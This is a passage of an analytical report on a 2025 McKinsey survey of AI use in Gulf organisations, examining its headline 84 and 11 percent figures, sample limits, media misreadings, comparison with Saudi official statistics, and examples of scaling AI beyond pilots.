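# The survey finding that 84 percent of Gulf organisations use AI and 11 percent earn measurable value from it

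## The survey behind the headline

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) has six members: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Governments and state-linked companies there have committed billions of dollars to data centres and technology partnerships, hoping to make the region an international centre for artificial intelligence. How far the region's own companies and public bodies use AI, and what they earn from it, is a separate question. In August 2026, news outlets reported that about 84 percent of Gulf organisations use AI, but only about 11 percent get measurable value from it.

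Both numbers come from one survey, which the management consultancy McKinsey & Company ran in August and September 2025 with the GCC Board Directors Institute (GCC BDI), a membership body for company directors. *The state of AI in GCC countries* (Alatovic, Isherwood and colleagues, 2025) presented the results that November. The answers were about a year old when they made news again. The phrase "measurable value" is looser than McKinsey's own wording. The 11 percent are organisations that have taken AI beyond trials and whose respondents credit it with at least about 5 percent of earnings.

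### The organisers

McKinsey sells advice on AI, partly through its specialist arm QuantumBlack, and the survey report represents QuantumBlack's views. GCC BDI is a not-for-profit company that trains directors and promotes good corporate governance. According to its membership brochure, *Develop Your Networks* (2024), it has over 4,000 members, made up of directors, senior executives and board secretaries.

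McKinsey was one of the eight companies that founded the institute in 2007, along with Saudi Aramco and the chemicals company SABIC, according to GCC BDI's *strategic partners and affiliates* page. McKinsey is still a strategic partner and has a representative on the institute's Board of Governors, though GCC BDI describes itself as completely independent. Because of these ties, the institute's name on the report should not be treated as an outside check on McKinsey's work.

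McKinsey also has a commercial interest in finding that many organisations use AI and few profit from it, because it sells help with that problem. Nothing suggests that this interest distorted the counts. It matters more for the explanations and advice that Alatovic and colleagues add, which rely heavily on earlier McKinsey publications.

### How McKinsey ran the survey

The survey was an online questionnaire, which 139 senior executives and board directors filled in. McKinsey also interviewed 14 senior executives about what drives or deters the use of AI. The respondents came from all six countries and from five broad sectors:

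- industry, energy and infrastructure;
- financial services;
- consumer and professional services;
- social services, healthcare and education, including the public sector;
- technology, media and telecommunications.

Each of the 139 respondents answered for an organisation, which is why the results are reported as findings about "Gulf organisations". Senior people are a reasonable choice for questions about budgets and strategy, but they may know less about which departments use AI every week. Two executives from the same group could both have answered, and Alatovic and colleagues do not mention checking for this.

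They also do not say how they found the respondents, how many people they invited, or how the answers divide among the six countries. GCC BDI's members would have been an obvious group to invite. If most respondents were members, the sample leans towards organisations with formal boards and directors interested in governance training, and a small family shop in Muscat was unlikely to be included. The survey is best read as describing larger and more formally run organisations, and even for those it is not a random sample.

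All the answers are self-reported. Alatovic and colleagues warn that they may reflect personal bias, and that respondents may have understood the questions differently despite the explanations they received. This caution applies most to the earnings question. Whether a company uses AI in its call centre is a fairly simple fact, but the share of its earnings that AI produced is an estimate, which respondents could have made in quite different ways.

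McKinsey and GCC BDI had worked together on two earlier Gulf surveys. The first, McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* (May 2023), is the source of the 62 percent figure that news reports often compare with the 84 percent. The second, McKinsey's *The state of gen AI in the Middle East’s GCC countries* (2024), covered 140 executives and asked only about generative AI. It defined "value realizers" by their earnings from generative AI, so that group cannot serve as a baseline for the 11 percent in 2025.

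### Terms

An organisation counts as a user of AI if it regularly uses AI in at least one business function, which is a type of work such as marketing and sales, human resources or manufacturing. The questionnaire listed nine functions, plus "other".

AI here means any kind of AI. It includes generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images, code or other content on request, and older techniques that sort, predict or detect. Careem, a Dubai-based delivery and transport company, had used AI to block 35,000 fraudulent users by the time of the McKinsey survey of 2023. A company that used AI only for that kind of task would still count as using AI.

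An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out several steps of a task with little human direction. If a customer wants a refund, a chatbot might draft a reply, while an agent might look up the order, issue the refund and send the reply. Sixty percent of respondents said their organisations used agents to some extent, but this figure includes everything from early exploration to full deployment.

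A pilot is a first, limited deployment of an AI application to see whether it works. Scaling then extends the application to everyone in the organisation who could use it. Karan Soni, a co-author of the report, gave the example of a recruitment tool in an interview for The National's *Most Gulf companies stuck in 'pilot purgatory' when using AI*. Trying out such a tool is cheap and easy, but scaling it means getting all 20, 30 or 40 of the company's recruiters to use it effectively, which is slower and harder.

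EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes, is a standard measure of operating profit. A company with sales of $100 million and operating costs of $80 million has an EBIT of $20 million, and 5 percent of its EBIT is $1 million. McKinsey's global surveys use the term EBIT in their questions, but the Gulf report refers only to "earnings", without specifying which measure respondents were to use.

### The main results

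| Result | Share | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one business function | 84% | 131 |
| Is scaling AI or has fully scaled it | 31% | 135 |
| Is a value realizer | 11% | not published |
| Plans a bigger AI budget in the coming year | 89% | not published |

The 11 percent who are value realizers and the 89 percent who plan to spend more come from different survey questions, so the two groups can overlap. Their sum of 100 is a coincidence. Even if every value realizer plans to spend more, that still leaves roughly 78 percent of respondents whose organisations are not value realizers and plan to spend more. Most Gulf executives in the survey therefore did not treat a modest return so far as a reason to stop.

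The percentages represent quite small numbers of people, so a handful of different answers would have changed the headline noticeably. The 84 percent is 110 respondents and the 31 percent is about 42. The 11 percent is about 15 people if the base is the whole sample, and only 13 respondents from value realizers answered the later question about their organisations' capabilities.

The base also changes from one result to another, which inflates one of the report's comparisons. Alatovic and colleagues report that AI use grew fastest in product and service development, from 13 percent in 2023 to 36 percent in 2025, a rise of 23 percentage points. But the 2023 share is out of all 119 respondents to the question, whether or not they used AI, while the 2025 share is out of only the 110 whose organisations use it. Thirty-six percent of 110 is about 40 organisations, or about 30 percent of all 131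 that answered in 2025, which reduces the rise to about 17 points. McKinsey also merged a separate research and development category into this function in 2025. AI use in the function probably did grow, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

The sector figures count the organisations that use AI, with 32 in industry, energy and infrastructure, 22 each in financial services and in consumer and professional services, and 16 in each of the other two sectors. Without the number of respondents in each sector, nobody can tell whether energy companies use AI more than banks do or simply answered the questionnaire in larger numbers. Soni told EnterpriseAM, a business news service, that energy and infrastructure respondents were heavily represented in the sample and that readers should not take this as a sign that the sector leads.

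### How the wording changed

The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, covered the report on 13 November 2025. Its article correctly reported the organisers, the 139 respondents, and the 84 and 31 percent figures. But The National wrote that only 11 percent were "generating measurable financial returns from their investments", and omitted both the threshold of 5 percent of earnings and the requirement that the organisation be scaling AI.

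This changes the meaning a good deal. A company that can trace 3 percent of its earnings to AI has a measurable return, but McKinsey would not count it among the 11 percent. Other outlets went further. MENA TECH's undated article *AI spending surges in the GCC* said 11 percent of businesses were "generating profits from their AI investments", which suggested that the rest were breaking even or losing money. The *AI & Data in Energy* feature in OGN, an energy trade publication, said 11 percent "generate earnings from implementations". EnterpriseAM put "only 11% are seeing returns" in its headline, but gave the 5 percent threshold correctly in the text.

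The Gulf report has no figure for organisations that attribute some earnings to AI but less than 5 percent. McKinsey's worldwide survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 37 percent of respondents attributed at least some EBIT to AI, while only about 6 percent attributed 5 percent or more and also called the impact "significant". If the Gulf is at all similar, the share of organisations with some return is several times the share that passes McKinsey's test, and the claim that "only 11 percent see returns" is wrong.

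Journalists are only partly to blame. Alatovic and colleagues introduce the 11 percent by remarking that few organisations have extracted value from their AI investments, and a reporter in a hurry could fairly conclude that the other 89 percent had extracted none. The questionnaire also asked which risks respondents considered relevant to their adoption of generative AI, and 53 percent chose inaccuracy. An executive can consider a risk relevant without it slowing adoption, but the text of the report called inaccuracy one of the most significant barriers to AI adoption, and EnterpriseAM then listed it among the top barriers to wider deployment.

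By mid-August 2026 the figures had appeared in Infomineo's *Fast on AI, Slow on Value*, a web page from a company that sells data and AI services. The page is in some ways more careful than the newspaper coverage, since it gives all three conditions for a value realizer and includes the fieldwork dates in its list of sources. Yet its opening summary repeats the earlier mistake by stating that "Very few organizations can attribute earnings to AI". News items that month also gave the 11 percent as the share of organisations getting measurable value. They show only that the figure was circulating, because no one had put new questions to Gulf executives.

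### Whether there is a newer edition

No newer Gulf edition appears to have come out by the summer of 2026. The web version of McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* still carried the 2025 results at the end of July, and in mid-August Infomineo still cited the November 2025 report for the 84 and 11 percent figures.

The worldwide survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, published on 25 August 2026, has a very similar title but does not update the Gulf figures. It does give a rough idea of what might have changed in a year. Worldwide, the share of respondents reporting that their organisations were scaling AI rose from 38 to 44 percent, while the share attributing any EBIT to it stayed about the same. If the Gulf followed the same pattern, its 31 percent figure is more likely to be out of date than its 11 percent figure, though only a new survey of the region could confirm this.

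## What counts as using AI

The 84 percent comes from the question about which business functions regularly use AI. Respondents could tick any number of functions, and one tick was enough to count the organisation as using AI. In 2023, 62 percent of 119 respondents, or about 74 people, ticked at least one.

A rise of 22 percentage points is too big to be due to chance alone. If both groups were random samples, the true rise would probably be between 11 and 33 points. But there is no evidence that either sample was random, and Alatovic and colleagues do not say whether the same organisations answered both times. Some of the rise could therefore come from a change in who responded.

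The published wording does not define "regularly", and respondents seem to have interpreted it broadly. In a separate question about stages of deployment, 27 percent said their organisations were only experimenting with AI, meaning early tests, and 15 percent said they were not using it at all. Only 16 percent selected no function in which their organisation regularly used AI, so nearly all the experimenters must have counted as regular users.

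### Use by function

AI is most common in marketing and sales and in service operations, which include customer care and field services. The published chart shows large rises in every function with figures for both years, but the change of base that inflates the product development figure affects them all. The last column below puts the 2025 shares on the same basis as the 2023 shares.

| Function | 2023 | 2025, as published | 2025, out of all 131 |
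|---|---|---|---|
| Service operations | 29% | 45% | about 38% |
| Marketing and sales | 34% | 45% | about 38% |
| Product and service development | 13% | 36% | about 30% |
| Human resources | 14% | 34% | about 28% |

On this basis, the rise in marketing and sales shrinks from 11 points to about 4, which could be chance in samples of this size. Product development and human resources still show clear growth. The headline rise from 62 to 84 percent is unaffected, because both figures are shares of all respondents.

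Alatovic and colleagues link the 23-point jump in AI use in product and service development to companies redesigning how they develop products and adding AI features to them. That may be right, but the survey asked only whether the function regularly used AI. A product team that summarises customer feedback with a chatbot would have counted the same as one that rebuilt its whole development process.

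In 2025, just over a quarter of the organisations using AI used it in software engineering and IT, and a similar share used it in strategy and corporate finance. Another 22 percent used it in risk, legal and compliance, 20 percent in supply chain and 10 percent in manufacturing. These groups overlap, since the shares for all ten options add up to 272 percent, an average of 2.7 options per organisation. Only 11 organisations used AI in manufacturing, although 32 of those using AI were in industry, energy and infrastructure. Much of the use in those industries may therefore be in offices.

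### Hard cases

A construction company with 5,000 employees would count as using AI if its ten-person marketing team used a chatbot every Monday to draft social media posts, because marketing is a business function and weekly use is regular. It would count even if the other 4,990 employees had never used AI. Saudi Aramco built a generative AI model with 250 billion parameters from decades of its own operational data, and uses it to help analyse drilling plans and costs. A company like that would have the same weight in this survey as the construction company.

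Unapproved use is harder to classify. Suppose the lawyers at a trading company paste contracts into ChatGPT on their own phones. McKinsey asked what the organisation uses, so a director who doesn't know about this will leave the legal box empty. A director who does know might tick it, or might decide that the lawyers are using AI but the company isn't. If anything, hidden use makes the 84 percent too low.

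A bank whose only AI is a ten-year-old fraud-detection model should count, like Careem, and McKinsey's list put fraud under the risk function. But the respondent has to recognise the old model as AI, and one Gulf executive told McKinsey that "many people still equate AI with models such as ChatGPT". The published wording also does not settle whether a fraud system is AI if it applies fixed rules, such as blocking a card used in two countries within an hour, instead of learning from past cases.

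Holding companies matter most to the 84 percent figure. If a family group has 20 subsidiaries and only one, a retailer, uses AI, a board member answering for the group can truthfully say that it uses AI, and the whole group counts as one user. If McKinsey surveyed the 20 subsidiaries separately, the rate among them would be 5 percent.

### The Saudi official figures

Saudi Arabia's General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT) asks businesses about AI in its annual survey of information and communication technology, and its rates are much lower than 84 percent. *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%* (Arab News, 2025) reports that 27.6 percent of establishments used AI in 2024. *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (Arab News, 2026) gives a rate of 33.1 percent for 2025. It reports the change as a 20 percent rise relative to the 2024 rate, which is a gain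 of 5.5 percentage points.

| Sector | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Finance and insurance | 44.7% | 52.9% |
| Education | 42.1% | 51.0% |
| Transportation and storage | 38.3% | 44.4% |
| Professional activities | 39.2% | 43.9% |
| All establishments | 27.6% | 33.1% |

Other sectors were well behind in 2024, with manufacturing at 26 percent, construction at 25.8 percent and wholesale and retail trade at 25 percent. AI use rose in all five sectors in the table. The rise is good independent support for McKinsey's finding that AI use is growing, at least in the Gulf's largest economy, but the figures do not support a level near 84 percent.

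GASTAT's survey is far larger than McKinsey's and reaches far smaller businesses. For the 2024 survey, it drew 47,893 establishments from a register of all those engaged in economic activity in the kingdom, according to GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics for Establishments* (2026). The smallest size class starts at one employee:

- micro establishments have 1 to 5 employees;
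- small ones have 6 to 49;
- medium ones have 50 to 249;
- large ones have more than 249.

GASTAT included every medium and large establishment in the sample and drew the rest at random within groups defined by activity, region and size. Interviewers then phoned or visited them. GASTAT's *Methodology and Quality Report for the Statistics of the Survey of Access* (2026) shows that the 2023 sample included 595 establishments in finance and insurance alone, more than four times McKinsey's entire sample.

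GASTAT weights the answers, so including every large company does not bias the result towards them. A company that is certain to be selected counts as one company, while a corner shop with a one-in-fifty chance of selection counts as 50 shops. The published AI rate is a share of only those establishments that use the internet. About 98 percent of establishments have internet access, so including the rest would change the rate by less than one point.

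### Why the two rates differ

An obvious suspect is the definition of use, but here the difference in wording should push the Saudi rate up. In the questionnaire, GASTAT's *Survey of ICT Access and Use by Establishments 2024*, interviewers ask whether the establishment used AI at any time in the year for any of seven purposes:

- marketing or sales;
- production or service operations;
- business administration;
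- logistics;
- ICT security;
- accounting or finance;
- research and development.

The use does not have to be regular, so an establishment that drafted one document with a chatbot could answer yes. The questionnaire lists examples of AI, including chatbots, machine translation, face recognition and data analysis based on machine learning, which should help people recognise older systems. If McKinsey had asked its own respondents this question, the result would probably have been at least 84 percent. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in which organisations the two surveys reached and who answered for them.

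McKinsey and GASTAT survey different units. McKinsey's respondents answered for organisations, which could be whole groups. GASTAT surveys establishments, and its questionnaire distinguishes a head office from its branches, some of which do not keep their own accounts. If a bank runs a fraud model at its head office, McKinsey would get one yes from the bank, while GASTAT might get a yes from the head office and a no from a branch whose manager does not know about the model.

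Size is probably the biggest factor. Almost all businesses are small, so any count that gives each business equal weight is mostly a count of small ones. According to figures in the Oman Observer, Oman had 267,734 private enterprises at the end of 2024, of which 234,979 were micro-enterprises, 1,867 were medium-sized and 725 were large. If every medium and large enterprise used AI and no smaller one did, the national rate would be about 1 percent.

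Larger companies are also much more likely to use AI. In Ireland, 20.2 percent of all enterprises used AI in 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, while Fox's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025* reports a rate of 58 percent among large ones. In Cyprus, the rate was 9.3 percent overall and 35.1 percent among large companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises boost high speed connectivity and expand use of AI* (2025).

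A rough calculation shows that the 84 percent and 33.1 percent rates could both be right. Suppose Saudi Arabia had the same mix of business sizes as Oman, and 84 percent of its medium and large businesses and about 32.6 percent of its micro and small ones used AI. The national rate would then be 33.1 percent. This is not an estimate, because the size mix is borrowed from Oman and the 84 percent is assumed.

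The mix of sectors alone cannot explain the gap. Information and communication had the highest rate of any Saudi sector in 2025, with 61.1 percent of establishments using AI. A sample of only typical establishments from that sector would still fall more than 20 points short of McKinsey's 84 percent.

How McKinsey's respondents were selected is a bigger concern than the small size of the sample. The World Bank's 2025 Enterprise Survey of Kuwait interviewed only 150 establishments, about as many as McKinsey reached in all six countries. But the World Bank drew them at random from an official list of 38,062 businesses with at least five employees and reported contacting 553 to get the 150 interviews, so readers can tell whom the sample represents and how many businesses declined or could not be reached. McKinsey published no such information, and executives interested in AI were probably more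 willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it.

Recruiting survey participants online can produce high rates of reported AI use, even among small businesses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries in late 2025 and early 2026, and 61 percent reported using at least one AI-enabled application, according to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI*. The OECD recruited the firms through online platforms, so the sample leaned towards those already comfortable with digital tools.

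McKinsey's respondents were senior executives and directors, who can report AI use anywhere in the organisation but may also describe what they hope is happening. GASTAT's interviewers speak to someone at the establishment. In a shop with three employees, that could easily be the owner, who is likely to know whether the shop uses AI. A director of a large group is more likely to miss some uses, but needs to know of only one to answer yes.

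The Saudi rate should not be applied to the other five Gulf states, whose economies and business registers differ. Oman may provide a second official figure. Its National Centre for Statistics and Information planned to run a digital economy survey from May to mid-August 2026, according to Times of Oman's *NCSI to launch digital economy survey 2025 in Oman* (2026). The sample includes establishments from across the economy, but its stated purpose is to measure the digital economy's contribution to gross domestic product, so the survey may not yield a comparable rate of AI use.

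### Counting workers

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), another consultancy that sells advice on AI, surveys individual workers. Its 2026 AI at Work report found that 93 percent of frontline employees in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar use AI at least several times a week, according to Dayanand (2026), in *GCC Workers Say AI Could Do Half Their Jobs Within Three Years*. The share was 95 percent among managers and leaders. Bahrain and Oman do not appear in these results.

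The share of workers who use AI is higher than the share of organisations that do. This is possible because the two shares can differ by almost any amount. In an economy with 100 companies, for example, 90 might have five employees each and no AI, while the other ten have 1,000 employees each, all of whom use it. Only 10 percent of the companies would use AI, but about 96 percent of the workers would. If instead only one employee at each company used AI, all the companies would count as users but hardly any of the workers would.

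BCG's threshold is also stricter about frequency and looser about employer approval. The construction company's marketing team, which uses its chatbot on Mondays, would not qualify because BCG requires use several times a week. The lawyers with ChatGPT on their phones could qualify, because workers can report using AI whether or not their employer has approved it.

The 93 percent is still hard to accept as a figure for the whole Gulf workforce. It would mean that nearly all construction labourers, cleaners and drivers use AI several times a week. The figure is more believable for the people BCG surveyed, who presumably work mostly at a screen.

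Dayanand reports that 58 percent of frontline employees surveyed in the four countries said AI saves them at least eight hours a week, as did 67 percent of managers and leaders. These are workers' own estimates, and time saved does not automatically become profit. Worldwide, BCG found that 66 percent of frontline employees who regularly use AI get little or no guidance on what to do with the time. Sixty percent of Gulf frontline employees expect AI agents to be able to do at least half their job within three years, but this is a forecast, not a measure of current use.

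| Figure | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 84% of organisations, 2025 | Most of the larger, formally run Gulf organisations that answered use AI somewhere | "84 percent of Gulf businesses use AI", or any claim about how many employees do |
| 33.1% of establishments, 2025 | About a third of Saudi establishments use AI | A rate for large Saudi companies or for the other five states |
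| 93% of frontline employees, 2026 | Frequent use is normal among the workers surveyed in four Gulf states | A share of companies, or evidence that employers approved or paid for the tools |

Alatovic and colleagues overstate their finding when they write that AI use is "becoming embedded across the GCC economy". They base this on the spread of the 110 AI-using organisations over five sectors. That spread shows that the users are varied, but most businesses in the economy are of a kind the survey probably did not reach.

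### Small firms

The 84 percent figure is weakest as evidence about small firms. Small and medium-sized firms make up 94 percent of businesses in the United Arab Emirates, according to Ministry of Economy figures cited in *Trust in AI* (Sameh, 2026). In Kuwait, the World Bank counted 30,758 establishments with 5 to 19 employees and 717 with 100 or more, using a list that left out the very smallest businesses.

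Fortis, a vendor to small merchants, studied how they use AI. According to Sameh, its chief marketing officer, the merchants had started using ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek without outside help, mostly to write social media captions, think up campaigns and name products. Some asked for advice on prices, and a smaller number tried making product images. None of the merchants studied had explored AI for sales analysis or forecasting. Sameh says this is because a standalone chatbot cannot access a shop's sales data unless someone connects it.

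This is a vendor's account and gives no rate of use, but it helps interpret the official figures. A café owner who writes captions with ChatGPT every week would count as an AI user under both McKinsey's question and GASTAT's. The one-third of Saudi establishments that use AI could therefore include many that do no more with it than this.

Sameh also cites a 2025 study of 315 respondents from small and medium-sized hospitality firms in the United Arab Emirates. Support from top management, pressure from competitors and government regulation predicted the intention to adopt AI better than the technology's perceived usefulness did. The study cannot fill the gap either, because it measured intention to adopt AI rather than actual use.

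For now, the Saudi national rate is the best guide to AI use among small firms, since micro and small businesses almost certainly dominate it. GASTAT could provide a better guide by publishing AI use by size of establishment, because its questionnaire already records both the number of employees and the use of AI. Its list of published indicators includes that breakdown for computer use, but breaks down AI use only by economic activity.

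## What counts as moving beyond a pilot

The 31 percent comes from a question that asked respondents to McKinsey's survey to describe their organisation's use of AI. Alatovic and colleagues sort the 135 answers into four stages of deployment. A "use case" here is one job that an organisation gives to AI, such as screening job applications.

| Stage | McKinsey's description | Share |
|---|---|---|
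| Not using | none | 15% |
| Experimenting | Early testing of the technology | 27% |
| Piloting | Implementing a first use case | 27% |
| Scaling or fully scaled | Deployment growing across the organisation, or full deployment and integration | 31% |

The last stage combines organisations that have started to expand their use of AI with those that have fully deployed it. It includes both a retailer that extended a chatbot from its Dubai office to its Riyadh office last month and a bank with AI built into every department. Alatovic and colleagues do not report the two groups separately, so the share of organisations with full deployment could be anywhere between almost nothing and 31 percent.

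Respondents chose which stage their organisation had reached. The published descriptions set no minimum number of users, sites or departments, so two directors of the same bank could reasonably choose different stages. A company running a dozen separate pilots fits none of the descriptions exactly, because it is well past its first use case but may not be extending any of the pilots.

Alatovic and colleagues write that nearly all organisations use AI but "more than two-thirds haven't moved beyond pilots". That figure includes the 15 percent that do not use AI. Among the organisations that do, about 36 percent are scaling it and about 64 percent are experimenting or piloting. The National overstated the findings in its headline, which described most Gulf companies as "stuck in 'pilot purgatory'". Only 27 percent of respondents chose the piloting stage, and the published results do not show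 how long any of them had been at that stage.

### From pilot to scale

The recruitment tool Soni described is a good example of what has to change. Suppose a retailer with 30 recruiters tests a tool that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Two recruiters try it for three months on 500 CVs, all for shop assistant jobs, and they like it. The company then wants all 30 to use it for every vacancy, which means 60,000 CVs a year.

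| | Pilot | Scaled system |
|---|---|---|
| Live systems | Recruiters upload files by hand | The tool connects to the company's applicant database, with proper access controls |
| Data | 500 similar CVs | 60,000 a year for every kind of job, in Arabic and English, some of them poor scans |
| Staff | Two volunteers | 30 recruiters, including some who distrust the tool |
| Running costs | A small one-off bill | A yearly bill that may grow with the number of CVs |
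| Oversight | Recruiters check every ranking | Someone checks a sample, looks for bias and deals with complaints |
| Budget owner | The innovation team | The head of human resources, who has other uses for the money |

Volume makes the same error rate much more serious. If the tool misreads 2 percent of CVs, the two recruiters in the pilot have ten mistakes to catch. The scaled system makes 1,200 mistakes a year, and nobody reads every CV to catch them, because the organisation bought the tool to save that time.

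Recruitment is one of the easier places to start. Alatovic and colleagues note that CV screening and interview scheduling do not need much of a company's own data, so some organisations begin there while they put their older records in order.

The budget owner changes when a use case moves beyond a pilot, which is easy to overlook. The chief AI officer of a luxury goods company told McKinsey that each use case must have a clear definition of success, and that successful ones pass to the business team. At another organisation, an AI committee approves each use case before anyone builds it, and the expected benefit goes into the profit and loss forecasts, so someone has to explain if the money does not appear.

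Adding oversight to AI systems after launch may cost more than building it in from the start. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Q1 2026 Was Supposed to Be About AI Scale*, Hesham Fayed, who runs the Middle East and Africa business of the IT services company DXC Technology, says private companies that moved quickly are now adding security and controls to systems already in operation, which he describes as more complex and costly. He bases this on DXC's clients and gives no figures.

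The National cites a McKinsey rule of thumb that each dollar spent on technology requires 4 to 5 dollars on top for change management, which means getting people to adopt new ways of working. By that rule, if the retailer's software cost $100,000, the whole project would cost $500,000 to $600,000. A pilot budget that covers only the software therefore understates the full cost. The National does not explain where the ratio comes from, and McKinsey sells change management, so the ratio should not be taken as a measured average.

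Speaking to The National, Soni also estimated that change management in one area can take three to six months, while transforming an entire company takes one to four years, depending on its size. The shorter estimate applies to the recruitment tool, and the longer one to a large group that wants to rebuild most of its departments around AI.

### Is a low scaling rate a failure?

Giving every employee a chatbot licence may change very little, even though it looks like full deployment. National Bank of Kuwait (NBK) announced that it had rolled out Microsoft Copilot, an assistant that drafts documents and summarises information, to all employees, and called this the first in a series of planned AI initiatives. If a bank had no other AI, its director could honestly choose "full deployment", because everyone has the tool, or "implementing a first use case", because it is the first. NBK gave no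 figures for how many employees use Copilot or what they have achieved with it.

The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a much larger rollout in July. It had given Copilot to 26,000 civil servants in 27 government entities, bringing the total to 35,000 licences. The programme also includes training, certification and change management. However, the licence total only shows how many people can use Copilot. The number who use it every week and the changes in how they work would be better evidence of scaling.

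Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle all its small motor claims, with staff handling only the exceptions, and uses AI for nothing else. It would probably count as piloting in McKinsey's survey, although it has finished scaling if that means reaching everyone who could use an application. McKinsey asked about the whole organisation, and AI in one department is not "growing across the organisation". The closest description is "implementing a first use case". If counted as piloting, the insurer would not qualify as a value realizer, however much its claims system earned.

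Some pilots should also end. The luxury goods executive said of unsuccessful use cases, "we stop and move on". A logistics company might spend $50,000 testing a demand forecasting tool, find it no more accurate than the existing spreadsheet, and drop it. This would be a good decision and might save the company several hundred thousand dollars. In McKinsey's results, though, the company would still be at an early stage, or back at "not using" if it had no other AI.

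A low scaling rate is not in itself a failure. Nor can the failure rate of pilots be calculated from the 31 percent, which is a share of organisations. A company that stopped eight of its ten pilots and scaled the other two would be among the 31 percent.

Pilots are worrying when they work but never spread, or when nobody evaluates or stops them. Alatovic and colleagues say that companies too often launch pilots without clear links to business outcomes. They base this on their interviews and do not count how often it happens. A future survey could help show how common these problems are by asking how many pilots each organisation had started, stopped and extended, and why.

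### AI agents

Because the 60 percent figure for AI agents includes early exploration, a company could count if two engineers had spent a week testing one.

Sixty percent of respondents said their organisations used AI agents. On the stage question, only 31 percent said their organisations were scaling AI of any kind. Even if all of those organisations used agents, 29 percent of respondents would be at organisations that used agents without scaling any AI. That is nearly half of the agent users, and the true share is probably higher. The calculation is approximate because the report does not say how many people answered the question about agents.

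Alatovic and colleagues are more careful in their introduction, which says that many organisations are "piloting" agents. One executive told them that agents have "a direct link to the bottom line" because they cut overheads and shorten development, but the report has no figures on what agents earn or save to support this.

Later announcements need the same care, because a target or a signed deal does not show that agents are in use. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement has a target of more than 1,000 agents across the public sector. *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year deal in November 2026 with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 to use OpenAI's agent platform. A respondent might well describe such a deal as using agents to some extent, even before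 any were deployed.

### Gulf deployments in 2026

Reports from 2026 disagree about whether the region has moved beyond pilots since the survey. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East found that many Gulf organisations struggled to do so in the first quarter. Its article drew on five contributors, four of them executives at technology suppliers. MEED's *AI in region shifts to sector-scale rollouts* (2026) reports that the research company GlobalData sees the Middle East and Africa moving from isolated pilots to rollouts across whole sectors. But several of GlobalData's examples are national programmes, such as compulsory AI literacy for Saudi undergraduates, which do not show that companies are scaling AI. Neither article gives the number of organisations at each stage.

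Statements from the organisations themselves are more specific, though they are also publicity. In one of the clearest cases, ADNOC (2026) announced in August that it had worked with the oilfield services company SLB to deploy an AI platform across its fleet of more than 120 drilling rigs. The platform analyses live data from the rigs to identify potential problems early. It also replaces several older tools, which companies rarely give up for a trial.

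ADNOC says the platform reduces engineering effort by 30 to 40 percent and lets engineers support two to three times more rigs. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same work, because a 40 percent cut in the effort per rig would let the same engineers cover only about 1.7 times as many rigs. The larger figure may refer only to monitoring, but ADNOC does not explain how it measured either one.

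ENERGYai is a system of AI agents for tasks such as analysing seismic surveys. ADNOC and AIQ, an Abu Dhabi AI company, tested it for 90 days with data from over 15 percent of ADNOC's wells. They reported that accuracy improved by 70 percent in major aspects of seismic interpretation. The trial had ended by early 2025, according to Rigzone's *ADNOC, AIQ Complete Trial Phase of Agentic AI Solution*.

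The rollout contract runs for three years and covers all of ADNOC's exploration and production assets, according to *ADNOC, AIQ sign $340m deal to deploy AI across upstream operations*. The petroleum engineering magazine JPT reported a plan to test five agents at several sites before extending the system to thousands more wells. In its review of 2025, ADNOC wrote that deployment had started that year. A 90-day trial thus led to a rollout of about three years, within Soni's range for large changes.

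In *ADNOC's agentic AI moment*, the energy conference organiser ADIPEC expects the real test to come when the system reaches fields with very different geology and older software. The retailer would have a similar problem if its recruitment tool had to process scanned CVs and unfamiliar jobs.

The evidence for banks is less detailed. Evident, which ranks banks on their use of AI, placed Emirates NBD first among the region's large banks in 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Emirates NBD ranked first in the inaugural Evident AI Index for Banks*, Evident found that the bank's early investments were "beginning to translate" into scaled use cases, with especially strong reported results in human resources. Most of the other examples lack an outside assessment like this one, but it describes scaling that was only beginning.

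Saudi Aramco's *Building the AI future* reports 442 AI use cases identified by late 2025, with more than 200 deployed and more than 100 in development. In January 2026, its chief executive, Amin Nasser, spoke of 500 use cases and said that 100 "went from pilots to actual deployments", according to Oil Review Middle East's *Aramco highlights its AI leadership at World Economic Forum*. The 100 may be only the most recent deployments. If it is the total, the share deployed is a fifth, compared with nearly half in the earlier figures.

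Such counts also depend on what a company calls AI. Aramco's *Annual Report 2025* lists among its AI systems one that guides drilling underground, and Aramco credits it with cutting the average drilling time by two days per well. The report also lists a model that coordinates the company's Saudi refineries and other downstream plants using linear programming, a mathematical method from the 1940s. Many executives would overlook this model when counting AI systems, as they might a bank's old fraud detector.

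These examples show that Gulf organisations can take AI well beyond a pilot, but not that the 31 percent has risen. Aramco had over 200 deployments by late 2025, and ADNOC had introduced more than 200 AI use cases by that November, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). Both companies would probably have counted as scaling AI at the time of the survey. They are also huge, state-controlled and rich in data, so their progress is a poor guide to that of a family-owned retailer.

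Even an organisation that deploys AI on Aramco's scale may not be among the 11 percent. Aramco valued the benefits of its AI in 2025 at $2.6 billion, only about 1.3 percent of its adjusted EBIT of $199 billion.

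## What counts as measurable value

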